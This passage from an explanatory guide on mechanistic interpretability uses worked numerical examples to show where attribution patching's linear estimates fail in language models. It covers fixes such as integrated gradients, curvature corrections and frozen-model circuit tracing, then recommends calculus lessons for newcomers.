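In GPT-2 small, Nanda found the estimate good for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. Normalization is one likely reason. Suppose a patch changes the stream from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the next step divides the vector by its length. Both vectors have length 1, so the step leaves them unchanged and its output changes by (−1, 1). The Jacobian of this step at (1, 0) is [[0, 0], [0, 1]], and multiplying the patch's change by it gives a predicted change of (0, 1). The prediction misses the drop in the first coordinate because it moves along the tangent to the unit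 circle instead of around the circle. One head's output is usually a small part of the stream, so replacing it turns the vector much less.

### A sigmoid, and the slopes along the way

Linear estimates can also be far off for attention weights. When only one key changes, its attention weight is a *sigmoid* of its score, the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose a patch lowers the input to the sigmoid from 4 to 0. The weight falls from 0.982 to 0.5, a change of −0.482. The slope at 4 is only 0.0177, so the linear estimate is −4 × 0.0177 = −0.071, about a seventh of the true change. If the patch instead raises the input from 0 to 4, the slope at 0 is 0.25, so the linear estimate is a rise of 1, which would give an impossible attention weight of 1.5.

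A single slope fails here because the slope changes along the way. Splitting the path from 4 to 0 into four steps of length 1 and taking the slope at the middle of each gives 0.028, 0.070, 0.149 and 0.235. These add up to 0.483, almost exactly the size of the true change. As the steps shrink, the sum becomes an integral. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, which Sanderson covers in Chapter 11, the integral of the slope equals the total change.

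Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, built this idea into a method called *integrated gradients*. It moves in a straight line from a *baseline* input x′ to the actual input x and gives each coordinate i the credit

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

where F is the model's output and ∂F/∂xᵢ its partial derivative. The credits always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to approximate the average, and up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise users to check that the credits add up and to take more steps if they don't.

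Completeness fixes the total credit, but how it is split between the inputs depends on the baseline and the path. For the function xy with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 2), the straight-line path gives each coordinate a credit of 3. With the baseline (1, 0), the total is still 6, but x gets 2 and y gets 4. If the path instead starts at (0, 0) and moves x to 3 before changing y, the product stays at zero while x changes, so x gets nothing and y gets all 6. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal credit. They concede that averaging over several paths can also do this, and that the choice between such methods is somewhat subjective.

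The suggested baseline for images is black, but a black pixel then always gets zero credit, even if the model relies on its being black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting with built-in assumptions about what it means for a feature to be missing. Most later variants that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists change either the baseline or the path, so they still require a choice of baseline. Patching makes this choice more explicit because the baseline is a second prompt, and the result explains a particular contrast, such as why the model chose "Mary" and not "John".

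### Integrated gradients for circuits

A circuit includes the connections, or *edges*, between its components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in the graph that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) analyzes, so patching each one is slow even in a small model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) scores edges with the linear estimate instead, and finds circuits better than earlier automated methods did.

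Hanna and colleagues averaged the gradients over five blends of the two prompts' embeddings. One backward pass per blend covers all the edges, so the computation is only about five times as much. Averaging also lets them score edges with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. Plain attribution patching can't use this score. The divergence is zero before any patch and never negative, so the original run is at a minimum, where every slope is zero, and plain attribution patching would estimate that no edge matters.

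They then tested whether each circuit was *faithful*, meaning that GPT-2 could still do the task when activations from the other prompt replaced those on every edge outside the circuit. On six tasks, their circuits were at least as faithful as those from the plain estimate. Exact patching sometimes found even more faithful circuits. Blending the prompts changes all the activations at once, so the scores only approximate the effect of patching one edge.

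### Two failures in larger models

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter but get a low estimate. These misses are worse than false alarms, because a researcher can check the highest estimates with exact patches but will never check a component far down the list. The team found two common causes of such misses in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

The first is saturated attention, as in the sigmoid example. Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. If the score changes by 3 for each unit of attention weight, the plain gradient estimate for the drop from 4 to 0 is 3 × −0.071 = −0.21, and the corrected estimate is 3 × −0.482 = −1.45. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes.

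The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 5 directly but lowers it by 4.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the linear estimate makes the indirect effect 4% too large, the total becomes 5 − 4.992 = 0.008, which is 25 times too small. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and average the absolute values of the results. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer responsible for the −4.8 gives an estimate of 5, and the average comes to about 0.46. That overstates the true effect, but it is large enough to prompt a researcher to measure the neuron's effect exactly.

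The attention fix accounted for most of the improvement on attention components. The extra backward passes recovered a few neurons that had been badly underrated, but helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt. For neurons, they recommend plain attribution patching when averaging over many prompts. Even the plain version beat every other shortcut they tried, including patching random groups of components together. They also patch random subsets of the components that the method ranked low, to get a statistical upper bound on the largest effect it missed.

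These tests compared rankings, not the sizes of the effects. They covered single neurons and parts of heads; Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary patching for whole layers.

### Adding curvature, or a few exact measurements

Newer work measures the size of the errors. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series, which Sanderson introduces for functions of one variable. With several inputs, the second derivatives form a matrix H, the *Hessian*, and the estimate becomes

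δ · ∇M + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ = a′ − a. The full Hessian would be enormous, but the formula needs only the vector Hδ, which takes one more backward pass. For large patches they split the path into several steps and apply the formula at the start of each.

For the sigmoid, the different estimates are:

| Method | Estimated change from 4 to 0 |
|---|---|
| Slope at 4 | −0.071 |
| Slope and curvature at 4 | −0.207 |
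| Slope and curvature, four steps | −0.479 |
| Slope at the middle of each of four steps | −0.483 |
| True change | −0.482 |

In language models, Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of the true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
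| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

Using curvature greatly improves results on the name task in two of the models, but in Pythia a single step overshoots and doubles the error. Curvature hardly helps with facts. Integrated gradients with ten steps hardly helped with facts either, in the smaller models where Zhang and Wang could run it, so a handful of smaller steps isn't always enough. They judged integrated gradients infeasible in models with 8 billion parameters, because following a separate path for every head would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Where both methods were feasible and used the same amount of compute, they usually tied.

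Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network after the patched component, not to the nonlinear function at that component. Correcting neurons with only their own curvature produced errors above 750%. This result is compatible with the success of the attention fix because the two papers patched different parts of the network. A query or key feeds directly into the softmax, so one nonlinear step can dominate its error. Zhang and Wang patched head outputs and neurons, whose effects pass through many later steps.

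The ratio of the curvature term to the first estimate can also flag unreliable estimates. For the sigmoid, this ratio is 0.136/0.071, or about 1.9. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

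Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) avoid second derivatives in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, so they patch a small sample exactly and add the median error to every estimate they haven't checked. For example, if the sampled estimates are too low by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, all the others rise by 0.2. They use the remaining time to patch the components with the largest estimates exactly. In Gemma 2 9B, combining the two steps lowered the error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

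A component's error also tends to be similar across prompts for the same task. By learning these errors from a few prompts, Zhang and colleagues reduced the error in average effects on fact recall by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. This is encouraging because using curvature helps so little on that task. But the corrections have to be learned for each task, so they are best suited to long analyses. The researchers project that it can take up to a few thousand prompts before the corrections save more computation than it took to learn them.

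Estimates that work in one architecture may not work in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions* (2026) compared the estimates with exact patches in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found no significant correlation (r = 0.089).

### Making the problem linear by freezing parts of it

Another approach holds the nonlinear parts of the model constant. In the normalization example, treating the length as a constant 1 gives the right answer, (−1, 1), because the length is the same before and after the patch. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) describes relevance patching, a similar method that freezes some terms in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

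Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, take this furthest. They study an 18-layer model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in four steps:

1. Train a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the output of MLP layers from their input, using a few active features at a time.
2. Run the model on one prompt and record its attention weights and the numbers by which normalization divides.
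3. Treat all of these as constants, and replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features.
4. Use the Jacobian of what remains to compute how much each feature contributes to each later one.

Everything between two features is now linear, so the derivative gives the exact effect of a change of any size. Suppose a feature of strength 2 writes along (1, 0) at an earlier token. A head attends to that token with weight 0.5, its OV matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 3), and normalization divides by 1.5. If a later feature has the reading vector (0, 1), the contribution is 2 × 0.5 × 3 / 1.5 = 2. The later feature's input, before its nonlinear step, is exactly the sum of such contributions. Ameisen and colleagues draw the contributions as a graph and remove the weak parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes while reducing the behavior explained by 20%.

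The exactness applies to the frozen model. If the first feature doubled in strength, its contribution in the graph would double to 4. In the real model, a stronger feature might also change the normalization or the attention weights. The researchers compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. When they tested the graphs by changing features in the original model, the results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

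Freezing also prevents the graph from explaining why a head attended where it did. In terms of the sigmoid example, the graph includes what a head copies with a weight of 0.982, but not what would make that weight fall to 0.5. One of the prompts asks the model to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, and the model answers "DAG". The graph connects "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention, which the graph can't show. Explaining that effect would require a separate analysis of the QK matrices.

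The transcoder is another source of error. When the largest one replaced the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of the test prompts. The original model had answered these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so they were harder than average. For each graph, the researchers add whatever the transcoder missed as nodes with no inputs. The numbers then match the original model's, but the graph doesn't show where those nodes come from. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, have since replicated and extended the method.

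### Which lessons to watch, and what to study next

A newcomer with little time can watch six of the 16 calculus lessons: the paradox of the derivative (Chapter 2), the chain rule (5), integration (11), higher derivatives (13), the first lesson on Taylor series (14) and the derivative as local stretching (16). The lesson on e is useful for understanding the sigmoid and softmax, and the one on sines and cosines is useful for circular features. Newcomers can leave the formal definition of limits and L'Hôpital's rule for later.

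ThinkingBeyond, which runs a program on mathematics and AI for high school and undergraduate students, tells those in a hurry to skip integration. This is reasonable for learning how networks train, but integrated gradients are hard to understand without integration. For beginners, its guide puts Khan Academy's calculus course, which has practice questions, before Sanderson's videos. *Calculus help topic*, on the forum of the fast.ai machine learning course, also pairs the videos with Khan Academy. Exercises are especially important here because attribution patching requires learners to calculate derivatives and judge whether to trust them.

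ThinkingBeyond treats multivariable calculus as a separate subject, and Sanderson's Khan Academy course is the natural place to learn it. The lessons on partial derivatives, gradients, the multivariable chain rule and Jacobians are enough to start with, and the Hessian can come later. After that, learners can backpropagate through a small network by hand and check each derivative by changing the variable slightly and measuring how the output changes. Nanda's post comes with a notebook that compares attribution patching with exact patching on the sentences about Mary and John, so learners can see where attribution patching's estimates fail.
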